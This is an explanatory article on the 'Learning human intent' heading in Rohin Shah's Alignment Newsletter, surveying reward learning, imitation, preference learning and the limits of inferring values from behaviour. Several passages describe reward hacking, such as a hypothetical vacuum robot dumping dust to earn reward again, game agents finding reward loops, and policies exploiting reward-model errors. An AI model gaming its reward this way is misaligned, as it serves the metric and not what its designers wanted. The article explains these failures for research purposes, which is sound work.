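# "Learning human intent" as a heading in the Alignment Newsletter

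## What was the "Learning human intent" section?

"Learning human intent" was a section heading in the *Alignment Newsletter* (AN), in which Rohin Shah summarised and commented on new research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He sorted the papers and blog posts in each issue by subject. Under this heading he put work on how a machine might learn what a person wants, whether by explaining the person's behaviour, copying it, asking for comparisons or training a model of the person's judgements. He was using the heading by 28 May 2018, seven weeks after the first public issue. The newsletter ran to 173 issues, and the audio version of the last, in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, is dated 21 July 2022.

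Shah does not seem to have defined the phrase anywhere, so its meaning has to come from what he filed under the heading in the newsletter's issues and what he could have filed there but put elsewhere.

### A reading list that went public

Shah was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, when the newsletter began. Someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that members take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah already had a system for doing that and offered to do the whole job himself. For a little under two months, he wrote the emails only for CHAI. The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018, to Shah and one test recipient. He then announced the project, and by the second issue it had 141 subscribers.

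He told this story in a retrospective a year later. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates the retrospective to 10 April 2019 on its page about the newsletter (EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*). CHAI published a short notice about it nine days later, *Rohin Shah Publishes One Year Retrospective on the Alignment Newsletter* (2019).

By then he had 889 subscribers. Shah estimated that even if most technical safety researchers and most strategy and policy researchers had signed up, that would be only 100 to 200 people. To see who the rest were, he looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. Six were researchers with no public sign of interest in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), four belonged to the community that works on it, and five he could not easily find. He still wrote mostly for technical safety researchers,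 and relied on jargon and intuitions he expected them to share. A later version of the EA Forum page lists more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022.

Shah thought nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, and he worried slightly that a belief might spread just because it had appeared there. He decided this was unlikely for a single idea, since each issue contained so much else, but possible for a "big" idea that came up repeatedly. The "Learning human intent" heading came up repeatedly, though it's hard to say whether it counts as an idea. Excluding those from one CHAI colleague, he received comments on the newsletter's contents only about once every three or four weeks.

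### Rewards and policies

Much of the work under the heading starts from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error. At each moment, a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is in some situation (dusty rug, nearly full bin, low battery), does something, and gets back a number. The reward function is the rule that produces the number, and the policy is the rule by which the robot chooses what to do in each situation. Over many attempts, training adjusts the policy to make the total of these numbers as large as possible.

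In symbols, write *s*ₜ for the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ for the action the robot takes there, and *R* for the reward function. Training then looks for the policy that gives the highest expected value of

*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *γR*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ*²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for somewhat less. The designer supplies *R*. Whatever else the designer had in mind appears nowhere in the formula.

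Suppose *R* gives one point for each gram of dust the robot sucks up, and the room has 20 grams of it. A robot that cleans the room and stops gets 20 points (ignoring *γ*). A robot that keeps emptying its bin onto the floor and cleaning again gets 20 points each round, so after ten rounds it has 200, which makes this the better policy under the formula. The designer can stop this trick by taking away points for emptying the bin indoors, but the robot could still knock over a plant pot to make more dirt, and it isn't obvious where the list of corrections would end.

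This happens in practice. The 28 May 2018 issue, which has the heading, also reported OpenAI's release of Gym Retro, a collection of more than a thousand video games for training such systems. Shah noted that in some of the new games, including *Cheese Cat-Astrophe*, the trained systems had found endless loops that gave large rewards.

In *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, Shah (2018) led with a more general account of the difficulty, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, whose first author is Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The paper compares the designer of an AI system to an employer drawing up a contract. A complete contract would specify the best behaviour for every possible situation. Nobody can write one, so people sign incomplete contracts and rely on a shared sense of what is acceptable to fill the gaps. A designer cannot foresee every situation either, and misalignment comes from the difference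 between the written reward function and what the designer wanted. The paper concludes that AI systems will have to learn the common sense that people use to fill those gaps.

One way to avoid writing *R* by hand is "reward learning", in which the system infers *R* from evidence about people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from November 2018, proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback, then training a policy on it. Its stated goal is agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. By then, Shah had been using "intent" in his heading for about six months.

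### The spreadsheet behind the headings

In the retrospective, Shah told readers to think of him as someone who maintained "a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and happened to send out a list of the changes, rather than as someone who summarised papers every week. He had built the spreadsheet first, as a private database of his own reading to replace an earlier document, and had written a script that generated the email from it. "Learning human intent" was therefore a category in the database as well as a heading in the email.

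Shah complained that the newsletter was "a giant wall of text" and said that the categories were partly meant to give it some structure, which is a good reason not to read a heading as a theory of the field. But he also went back to the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, to recall what he had thought of a paper or to gather literature on a topic, and he remarked that the categories made intuitive sense to him. Labels that someone uses to find papers again have to reflect some real similarity between them, even if only that person sees it.

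Shah knew this subject well. In *What's been happening in AI alignment*, a talk from his sixth year as a PhD student, he said his research was about deep reinforcement learning in environments that involve humans. The biography printed with the talk adds that he was thinking about ways to specify good behaviour other than reward functions. His coverage was uneven in a way that matched his expertise. He admitted that he often left out good work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised reasoners, because he found it hard to understand. He thought the spreadsheet was pretty good on the subfields he knew best, although it had nothing from before 2018. A long list of papers under one heading therefore reflects what Shah read as well as how much research there was.

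An entry in the newsletter gave a title and authors, then usually a summary and a paragraph marked "My opinion". Some entries were only a title. The most important items went at the top as highlights, and their titles appeared again further down under the proper category. Alignment research had its own part of the issue, "Technical AI alignment", apart from AI policy and from research that simply made systems more capable. Its headings varied a good deal in the first weeks:

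| Issue | Date (2018) | Headings under "Technical AI alignment" |
|---|---|---|
| AN #2 | 16 April | Problems; Iterated distillation and amplification; Agent foundations; Reward learning theory; Handling groups of agents; Interpretability |
| AN #3 | 23 April | Problems; Technical agendas and prioritization; Iterated distillation and amplification; Agent foundations; Reward learning; Handling groups of agents |
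| AN #6 | 14 May | Problems; Scalable oversight; Miscellaneous |
| AN #7 | 21 May | Iterated distillation and amplification; Forecasting; Field building |
| AN #8 | 28 May | Problems; Learning human intent; Handling groups of agents; Interpretability; Verification; Miscellaneous |

Apparently a heading appeared only when Shah had something to put under it. Other issues had a heading for preventing bad behaviour. "Problems" was for accounts of what might go wrong or what the task was, such as the researcher Paul Christiano's post explaining that by alignment he meant an AI that is trying to do what humans want. Iterated distillation and amplification is Christiano's proposal, in which an AI learns from an overseer who breaks hard questions into easier ones. Interpretability is the attempt to make how a trained system works understandable to people.

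In one respect, the closest heading to "Learning human intent" was "Handling groups of agents". In AN #2, Shah filed a primer on voting theory there and commented that anyone doing reward learning would have to face the problem of combining different people's preferences. He therefore put the question of whose wishes count under a different heading from the question of how to learn them.

Shah did not sort papers by technique alone. In AN #3, *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, by Zeyu Zheng and colleagues, describes a system that learns an extra reward function, in addition to the task's own, to get better at the task. Although the title suggests reward learning, the method doesn't involve any person's wishes, and Shah put the paper with the reinforcement learning papers in the issue's capabilities section. In AN #8, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy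 Extraction*, by Osbert Bastani and colleagues, trains a decision tree, a kind of flowchart, to imitate a neural network's policy, because it is easier to prove things about a decision tree. This is imitation learning, but the tree imitates a network rather than a human, and Shah filed the paper under "Verification".

In these two, a system learns what a person wants in order to do it, but the heading also covered a robot that learns guards' aims in order to get past them. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Saurabh Arora and colleagues, which appeared in AN #8, describes a robot that must reach a goal without two patrolling guards seeing it. The robot watches the guards, infers what reward function would explain their movements, and uses this to predict where they will go. Shah filed the paper under "Learning human intent" even though he remarked that this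 use of the method seemed "not very important for AI alignment". Listing a paper under the heading was evidently not an endorsement, and Shah seems to have filed this one by its method more than its purpose.

### From "Reward learning" to "Learning human intent"

The heading "Reward learning theory" in AN #2 had one entry, a post by Stuart Armstrong on how utility functions relate to reward functions, listed by title only. A week later Shah used the heading "Reward learning", again with one entry. With so few entries, there is no way to tell whether the first heading was an early name for the second or whether Shah kept theory as a separate category.

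*Alignment Newsletter*, Shah's (2018) index of all the issues, lists four weekly issues between AN #3 and AN #8. *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (Shah, 2018) and AN #7 have no section on the subject under any name, but AN #8 has a "Learning human intent" section with seven entries. The name therefore changed at some point in the five weeks between 23 April and 28 May 2018.

The entry in AN #3, *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Siddharth Reddy and colleagues, was a slightly odd fit for the heading. In it, a person and an AI system together fly the craft in Lunar Lander, a simple landing game. The system receives the person's control input as part of its observations and learns a policy from them. The pair did better than either did alone. Shah pointed out that the person has to keep steering, whereas in the usual kind of reward learning the person can leave once the system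 has learned the reward function and is performing well.

The first entry under the new heading was also by Reddy and colleagues, and also used Lunar Lander. This time the system infers what the human pilot mistakenly believes about how the craft moves, and from that, what the pilot was trying to do. It then replaces the pilot's action with one that would achieve it. "Learning human intent" describes this accurately. The heading also fits three other entries in the issue whose titles concern imitation or learning a policy from observation, neither of which requires a reward function.

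Shah gave no reason for the change, either in AN #8 or in the retrospective.

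## What work was filed there, and how do the methods fit together?

Most papers Shah filed under "Learning human intent" describe a machine that learns by watching someone do a task. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) used people's failed landings in Lunar Lander. Other papers use more unusual evidence. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on people's facial expressions as they watched a simulated taxi. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers to tell whether a person or a machine was moving through a video game.

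The table below sorts everything under the heading in six issues from May 2018 to mid-2021: AN #8, *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (2018), AN #57, AN #94, AN #123 and AN #152. Six of 173 issues is a small sample, and not a random one, so the proportions are only a rough guide. The table has 20 entries but 19 papers, because *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* appeared by title in AN #8 and again, with a summary, three weeks later.

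| Method | Papers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Reddy and colleagues on mistaken beliefs, Arora and colleagues on evading guards, Brown and colleagues on machine teaching (AN #8); Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues on cooperative IRL, Xu and colleagues on related tasks (AN #11) | 5 |
| Imitation and other learning from demonstrations | Edwards and colleagues, *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (AN #8 and AN #11); Lee and colleagues, Sarafian and colleagues (AN #8); Edwards and colleagues, *Perceptual Values from Observation* (AN #57); Gangwani and colleagues, Milani and colleagues, Scheller and colleagues (AN #94) | 7 |
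| Preference learning | None | 0 |
| Reward modelling | Bahdanau and colleagues on following instructions (AN #11); Cui and colleagues on facial reactions (AN #123); Devlin and colleagues on human-like movement (AN #152) | 3 |
| None of these | Chitnis and colleagues on planning to give information (AN #8); Kosoy on delegation (AN #57); Schneider on sketches, Hayden and colleagues on the brain (AN #123) | 4 |

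Shah gave no summary of the papers by Brown, Lee, Sarafian and Chitnis, so their places in the table are based on their titles. The Chitnis paper's place is the least certain. The empty row is probably due to chance in which papers were sampled, since researchers were already training neural networks on people's comparisons in 2017.

The papers in the bottom row show how loosely Shah used the heading. In Johannes Schneider's, it is the human who learns, by drawing sketches that a machine can recognise more easily. The paper uses a drawing game in which a person has a minute to sketch a word and an AI system has to guess it. Schneider built a system that makes small changes to people's sketches so that they are easier to recognise. When people copied the altered sketches, the guesser got more of the copies right, and the copying took less time.

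Benjamin Hayden's paper, which involves no AI system, argues that the brain may not calculate the value of each option before choosing, and may instead learn directly what to do. Shah thought this was an important counterargument to the hope that inverse reinforcement learning would recover the values the brain computes. He added that people could still be optimising for something they never explicitly compute.

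Vanessa Kosoy's paper proves a theorem about an agent in a world with "traps" (mistakes it can never undo). If the agent can hand decisions to an adviser who always avoids traps and has at least a small chance of acting optimally, the agent can also avoid traps and still learn to do well. The agent learns from the adviser without trying to find out what the adviser wants.

AN #57 also has a separate "Reward learning theory" section, a heading also used in AN #2, which contains a post by Stuart Armstrong. So "Learning human intent" had not replaced that heading. In 2019 Shah was putting some theory in its own section, although evidently not Kosoy's theorem.

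### How the four methods work

Suppose a robot has to carry tools from a shed to a gate. Route A is short but crosses a flower bed, and route B goes around it. The owner cares about her flowers but hasn't told the robot.

With inverse reinforcement learning, the owner carries the tools herself a few times, and the system looks for a reward function under which her routes would have been good ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses that reward function to train the robot's policy. One difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same routes. A function that gives zero to everything fits whatever she does, because it makes every route equally good. Most versions also assume that she acts close to optimally, which is a problem if she took route B only because she had forgotten about A. A reward function that depends on camera images can also take a lot of demonstrations to learn,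 so Kelvin Xu and colleagues, in AN #11, used demonstrations of related tasks as a head start.

Imitation learning can skip the reward function. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to do what a person did in each recorded situation. This can work well. AN #94 covers a competition to find a diamond in Minecraft with limited computing power and practice. Nobody found one, but a team that used only recordings of human players came second with 42.41 points, while the best team that used only reinforcement learning came eighth with 8.25.

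The recordings don't even need to include the actions. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* describes a system that learns from sequences of situations, as someone might by watching a friend play a video game. It sorts the changes it observes into a few types, assuming each type comes from one unseen action. Then it practises briefly to find out which real action produces each type. On two simple control tasks, 50,000 observed situations and 200 practice steps were enough to match behaviour cloning from 50,000 situations with the actions included. Shah wasn't sure behaviour cloning had needed all 50,000 situations.

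An imitator has no way of knowing why the owner went round the flower bed, so it can go wrong when the garden changes. It may also be worse than its test results suggest. In AN #152, Shah pointed out that researchers usually test imitation on tasks that have a reward function, and can pick whichever version of their method scores best on it. Someone who needs imitation because their task has no reward function can't choose a version this way.

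Preference learning requires less of the owner, who only has to choose between two routes the system shows her, not carry the tools along one. The system infers a reward function from many such choices or, in some versions, fits a policy to them directly. This assumes that her preferences are orderly enough for a single function to represent. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the classic conditions, from a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. One is transitivity, which means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Her choices may also depend on something the system doesn't record. Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, gave the example of people comparing summaries, whose choices might reflect facts about themselves as well as the quality of the summaries.

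Reward modelling overlaps with preference learning because the judgements a network learns to predict can be comparisons, but they can also be simple labels. In the paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, the system had to arrange coloured shapes on a small grid to satisfy instructions such as "red square south of the blue circle". People had labelled some correct arrangements. One network learned to recognise correct arrangements, and its output served as the reward for a second network that learned to produce them.

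Shah liked this separation of "what to do" from "how to do it" because he expected the first to carry over better to new circumstances. In one test, the researchers made the red squares immovable. This shouldn't have affected the recogniser, but the policy's success rate fell from 98% to 52%, and further training raised it only to 69%. A few tasks had become impossible, but not enough to explain the gap. Shah guessed that the policy had settled too firmly on its old behaviour to explore alternatives.

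The reward model can also have errors that the policy learns to exploit. For instance, language models may learn to write longer answers because the reward model scores them higher. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes this failure to a biased reward model and too little restraint on the policy.

### One formula for several kinds of evidence

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) presents a way to treat demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of evidence alike. Shah made the paper a highlight of AN #89. He had given feedback on the manuscript, and one of the kinds of evidence it discusses comes from his own research.

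Their idea is that whatever a person does, she is choosing it from some set of options, and is more likely to choose options with a high reward. If *r*(*c*) is the reward of option *c*, the probability that she picks it is

*P*(*c* | *r*) = exp(*β* · *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*β* · *r*(*c*′))

where the sum runs over all the options *c*′ she could have picked, including *c*. The number *β* measures how reliably she chooses well. At *β* = 0 she picks at random, and as *β* grows she almost always picks the best option. With two options, this is a standard model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

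The system starts by assigning a probability to each possible reward function. When the person makes a choice, it multiplies each function's probability by how likely that choice would be under that function, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Take the garden again, with *β* = 1 and only two possible reward functions, equally likely at the start. A "speed" reward gives route A 2 and route B 1. A "flowers" reward gives A 0 and B 1. The system shows the owner both routes and she prefers B. The probability of that is

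- under "speed", *e*¹ / (*e*² + *e*¹) ≈ 0.27
- under "flowers", *e*¹ / (*e*⁰ + *e*¹) ≈ 0.73

Belief in "flowers" therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The increase is limited because, with *β* = 1, the owner often makes mistakes. With *β* = 5, the same answer would have raised belief to 0.99.

Later, she carries the tools along B herself, on a day when a third route, C, is also open. C scores 0 under both reward functions. The probability that she takes B is now *e* / (*e*² + *e* + 1) ≈ 0.245 under "speed" and *e* / (1 + *e* + 1) ≈ 0.576 under "flowers". If her two choices are independent given what she wants, the system can combine them:

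(0.731 × 0.576) / (0.731 × 0.576 + 0.269 × 0.245) ≈ 0.86

A plain imitator would also take B after watching her, but it would infer nothing about speed or flowers. If she then moved the flower bed onto B, the imitator would drive through it. A system that had learned the "flowers" reward and could see where the flowers were would have a reason to go another way.

In this account, a comparison and a demonstration differ only in the set of options. The system supplies the options for a comparison, but for a demonstration it has to assume what else the person could have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that this assumption may be wrong. Suppose route A was locked on the day of the demonstration. The owner was then choosing between B and C, which have the same scores under both reward functions, so her choice was no evidence either way and belief in "flowers" should have stayed at 0.73. A system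 that had no information about the lock would still have raised it to 0.86.

When a person's options aren't routes, the system has to translate them into robot behaviour. If the owner switches the robot off as it nears the flower bed, her options were to press the switch or leave it alone, which would lead the robot to stop where it is or finish its planned route. She evidently preferred that it stop. Shah's own contribution was to learn from the state in which people have left a place. If a carpet lies on the shortest path through a room and is still pristine, people have probably been walking round it, and the robot should too.

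Jeon and colleagues also let a simulated system choose which kind of evidence to ask for. Demonstrations were most informative early on, when the system knew little about the reward, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. The researchers did not expect the formula to cover every kind of feedback. They also noted that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* treats the effect of such wrong assumptions as a crucial question for all reward learning.

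### Three studies with people

Reddy and colleagues used almost the same formula, except that a player tends to choose actions that would work well if the game's physics were as the player imagines. A player who keeps crashing may be playing sensibly for a game with weaker gravity.

To find out what physics players imagined, the researchers needed tasks where they knew what the players wanted. They used nine versions of Lunar Lander, each with a different landing site, and searched for the physics under which people's button presses would have made the most sense. A single site wouldn't have been enough, because the belief that every button leads straight to the landing site would explain any presses. The system could then use its estimate of the imagined physics to replace the player's actions with ones that did what the player intended.

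Twelve people played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without it. The physics that best explained their play was slower than the real game's. With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the estimates helped with steering. The evidence that they help a system learn rewards is weaker, because the researchers tested that only on simulated users, who moved around a seven-by-seven grid with wrong beliefs about what their buttons did. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the users' rewards, but a version that used the estimated beliefs succeeded. The beliefs were also fairly simple. In the continuous tasks, including Lunar Lander, the model of the physics had at most seven adjustable numbers.

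A frown is harder to describe as a choice from a set of options. Cui and colleagues instead learned the link between people's reactions and the reward from data. Seventeen people watched a taxi move around a grid. It gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care, but the researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research.

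Before relying on a network, six of the researchers watched the viewers' faces alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and tried to rank the three objects by reward. Five did better than random guessing on average, but only one result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. So the faces carried some information about reward, though not everyone could read it.

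The network received measurements of facial movements and head motion but no information about the game. On held-out episodes with the same viewers, it ranked the objects significantly better than chance. The researchers then tried it live with ten new viewers, whose reactions changed what the taxi did. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi scored better than a random policy. The network also transferred to a robot that sorted cans for recycling. When the researchers averaged the network's outputs across viewers, the ranking of eight attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give.

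In AN #123, Shah summarised the result as a "yes" to whether machines can learn from the expressions people make anyway. That seems fair for this taxi task, but a random policy is a weak baseline, and money made it unusually clear which events were good and bad. The viewers also had nothing else to attend to, whereas someone cooking while a robot cleans the kitchen may be frowning at something unrelated to the robot.

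Devlin and colleagues wanted to measure how human an agent's movements look without asking people about every new version. They trained six classifiers on recordings of people and agents walking to a target in a commercial video game. The recordings needed no manual labeling because the researchers already knew whether a person or an agent had made each one. Shah presented this as a possible way to build a reward model with little labeling effort. The open question was whether the classifiers would agree with human judges.

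The researchers compared people with two kinds of agent they had trained by reinforcement learning. One received only a few numbers, such as its position and the direction of the target. The other also received a coarse image of how far away things were. Sixty judges each watched ten pairs of videos and chose the video in each pair that was more likely to show a human player. In pairs with a real person, they were right 84% of the time in one study and 77% in the other. In pairs of agents, they usually thought the agent that received the image looked more human.

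The two best classifiers agreed with the majority of judges 85% of the time when a pair of videos included a person. But when both videos showed agents, Shah reported that only one of the six classifiers did better than chance, at 52.5%, and that the worst scored 22.5%, although he thought the sample was only about 40.

Those pairs matter most for training, where the usual question is whether the latest version of an agent is better than the one before. Shah guessed that predicting human judgements well requires training on human judgements, perhaps after initial training on the free labels. Devlin and colleagues advised against using their classifiers directly as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

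## Did the grouping describe one research programme?

Nearly all the papers under "Learning human intent" address the same problem, which is that a machine can't observe what a person wants and has to work it out from evidence. But researchers wanted this knowledge for quite different reasons, and Shah came to doubt the most ambitious reason.

The newsletter itself carried the best case for treating the grouping as one research programme. Its issue *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* (AN #42, January 2019) led with an interview with Dylan Hadfield-Menell about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In this model, now usually called an assistance game, a person and an AI share the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. The person follows a "teaching strategy" and the AI a "learning strategy". Demonstrating a task, ranking options and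 choosing between two options are all ways of teaching, so methods whose algorithms look unrelated become versions of the same exchange. Hadfield-Menell called this a useful unifying framework for AI safety. The choice formula of Jeon and colleagues unites the methods in a similar way.

AN #42 also used the heading for an experiment by Rohan Choudhury, Gokul Swamy and colleagues, which tested whether it helps a robot to assume that people have hidden wants. The robot drove alongside a human. One version assumed that the human was roughly maximising an unknown reward, inferred that reward, and used it to predict the human's actions. Another used a neural network trained to predict those actions directly. The first version needed less data and coped better with unfamiliar conditions. With enough data the network did better, and it did far better when the human didn't fit the first version's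 assumptions.

### Ambitious and narrow aims

Shah himself drew the main distinction between aims in a series of posts on value learning from late 2018 and early 2019. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, he described ambitious value learning as learning a utility function (a rule that scores whole courses of events) that captures what humans care about. An AI that maximised it could make the world better than people could have made it themselves. To see whether this was possible in principle, he assumed unlimited computing power and data. A researcher could put a simulated person in any environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they did. Even so, Shah wrote in the comments that ambitious value learning was "probably not what we should be aiming for".

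Narrow value learning only has to produce the behaviour someone wants in a particular domain. Narrowness is partly a matter of degree. A system that learns which foods a person likes is very narrow, while one that helps her achieve her life goals is much less so. Shah considered plain imitation narrow, along with nearly all work on preference learning. He included most inverse reinforcement learning, because researchers often used it just to match a human's performance.

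Alignment in Christiano's sense is a different aim again. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its user likes them is aligned by this definition, even if she prefers oranges. Learning her preference would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. A system could also have an excellent model of what its user wants and no motive to act on it.

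Shah's heading is easy to misread because people came to call this aim "intent alignment", where the intent is the AI's rather than the person's. The newsletter's issues don't seem to define the heading, but Shah explained the phrase in passing in his talk surveying the field. He described learning human intent as a broad category of "communication protocols" for conveying a specification to an AI. The person might demonstrate the right behaviour, or evaluate behaviour the AI proposes. Shah treated this as a type of value learning, but said that a robot that learned to clean a room reliably would count, and that "specification learning" might be a better name. The topic list for Perry's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a podcast Shah appeared on in April 2020, puts specification learning and narrow value learning under one topic.

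"Intent" in the heading therefore probably meant what someone has in mind for a task, which fits the narrow aim best. This is an interpretation, since Shah gave the talk about two years after he began using the heading. He also didn't restrict the heading to narrow work, and in AN #42 he used it for a post that classified AI safety researchers' theories of human values.

### How Shah grouped the work elsewhere

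Between the newsletter and the talk, Shah wrote a long literature review, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020), which linked to more than 300 articles. The review and the talk divide up the field differently:

| Work | *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* | Shah's talk |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from demonstrations and feedback | "Current methods for learning human preferences", under value learning | "Learning human intent", under value learning |
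| Assistance games | "Uncertainty over the utility function", under value learning | A separate type of value learning |
| Intent alignment | Under robustness | Alongside value learning, but "somewhat different" |
| Recursive reward modelling | Under scaling to superhuman abilities | A way past the limits of human supervision |

(Recursive reward modelling trains AI assistants to help a person judge work that is too hard to judge alone.)

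Shah kept the papers on demonstrations and feedback together in both, so he evidently saw them as a group. But he separated them from Christiano's aim, which he put under robustness in the review because it concerns an AI that never fails catastrophically. None of this is strong evidence, though, because Shah warned readers of the review that work on AI safety "is hard to cluster" and recommended reading it without much attention to the hierarchy.

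### What behaviour can't settle

Whatever the aim, a system that infers wants from behaviour has to make assumptions about how well people choose. In the garden example, the owner preferred route B to route A, and this made the "flowers" reward more likely. That inference assumed that she tends to choose well (*β* = 1). Suppose that she might instead want speed but reliably choose badly, so that *β* = −1. The probability that she picks B is then

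*e*⁻¹ / (*e*⁻² + *e*⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

which is the same as for an owner who wants to protect the flowers and chooses well. The comparison can't tell these two owners apart.

More evidence would help. With route C also open, the bad chooser who wants speed takes B with probability 0.245, because she is drawn to C, which is worth nothing to her. The good chooser who wants to protect the flowers takes B with probability 0.576. If the robot started out undecided between the two, seeing the owner take B would raise its probability that she is the good chooser to 0.70.

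No amount of evidence would rule out a third owner, who wants the flowers crushed and also reliably chooses badly. For her, every score under "flowers" changes sign, and so does *β*. The formula depends only on *β* multiplied by the reward, so the two minus signs cancel and she would behave exactly like the flower lover in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divided a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces that behaviour. The proof is very short, because one possible planner doesn't depend on the reward and always outputs what the person actually does.

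This planner is absurd, but we can't rule out absurd explanations just by preferring simpler ones, which is the usual method. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would output the explanation, and absurd explanations do well on this measure. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, and another is that at each moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing. Both take hardly more code than a description of her behaviour. Reversing the sign of both reward and planner also adds little code, so we can't use simplicity to tell a reward function from its opposite.

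Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something (anchoring bias), and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include the size of every such effect. This argument is a conjecture, and Shah noted in his review that nobody had proved that simplicity doesn't work. The problem of reversed signs would remain either way. To solve it, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and can't get these from watching alone.

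People seem to make such assumptions all the time. One of the two assumptions behind *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* is that learning other people's intentions is easy enough that most humans can do it. In an interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (Perry, 2018), Shah suggested that people do it by assuming that others think the way they do. He isn't much of a dancer, but he can infer that someone dancing to hip-hop probably likes it, because he knows that he does things he likes. He also thought people were worse at this across cultures. Having lived in both India and the US, he had noticed that Americans often struggled to understand how Indians see family expectations. All this is compatible with the theorem, which rules out learning what people want from behaviour alone, because humans also seem to rely on assumptions about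 how others think.

Later theory has looked at less extreme cases. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions cannot be told apart, even with unlimited data, using several kinds of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons. They also studied when this ambiguity matters, since two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour may be equally useful. In 2024, Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that fairly mild mistakes about how a person chooses can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

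Irrationality can sometimes make a person's preferences easier to infer, though. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a hole, with two possible prizes beyond it. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever prize she preferred, so her choice wouldn't show which one that was. An optimist would take the risk and head for the prize she values more, but an observer has to know that she is an optimist to interpret her choice correctly.

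### Can a machine learn the biases?

One way to deal with an unknown planner is to learn it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Each simulated person moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of planner. One planned perfectly, and the others looked only a short way ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid being tempted, or were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each kind also had a noisy version, which was more likely to choose better moves but didn't always do so, for a total of twelve.

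The researchers used a neural network as the planner. In one condition, the system learned the planner from 7,000 examples of behaviour labelled with the true rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In another, without any true rewards, it first trained the planner to imitate a perfect one, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted the behaviour. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same network to imitate either a perfect planner or a noisily rational one, and kept it fixed while inferring the rewards. They scored each method by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned.

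| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assume a noisily rational planner | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result. Without some assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, the system found combinations of planner and reward that fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were useless. Learning the biases helped when the system made an assumption of this kind.

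Shah and colleagues were nonetheless fairly pessimistic, because the network was a poor planner. When they replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the score for the perfect demonstrator was 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two successful learning methods. They concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the gain from learning biases. Their full results are more mixed. The exact algorithm scored between 87.5% and 98.9% on biased demonstrators without noise, but only 8.7% on two of the noisy ones. Its average across all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%, well below the learned planners' averages. Which approach loses more therefore depends on how real people behave, which the experiment did not test.

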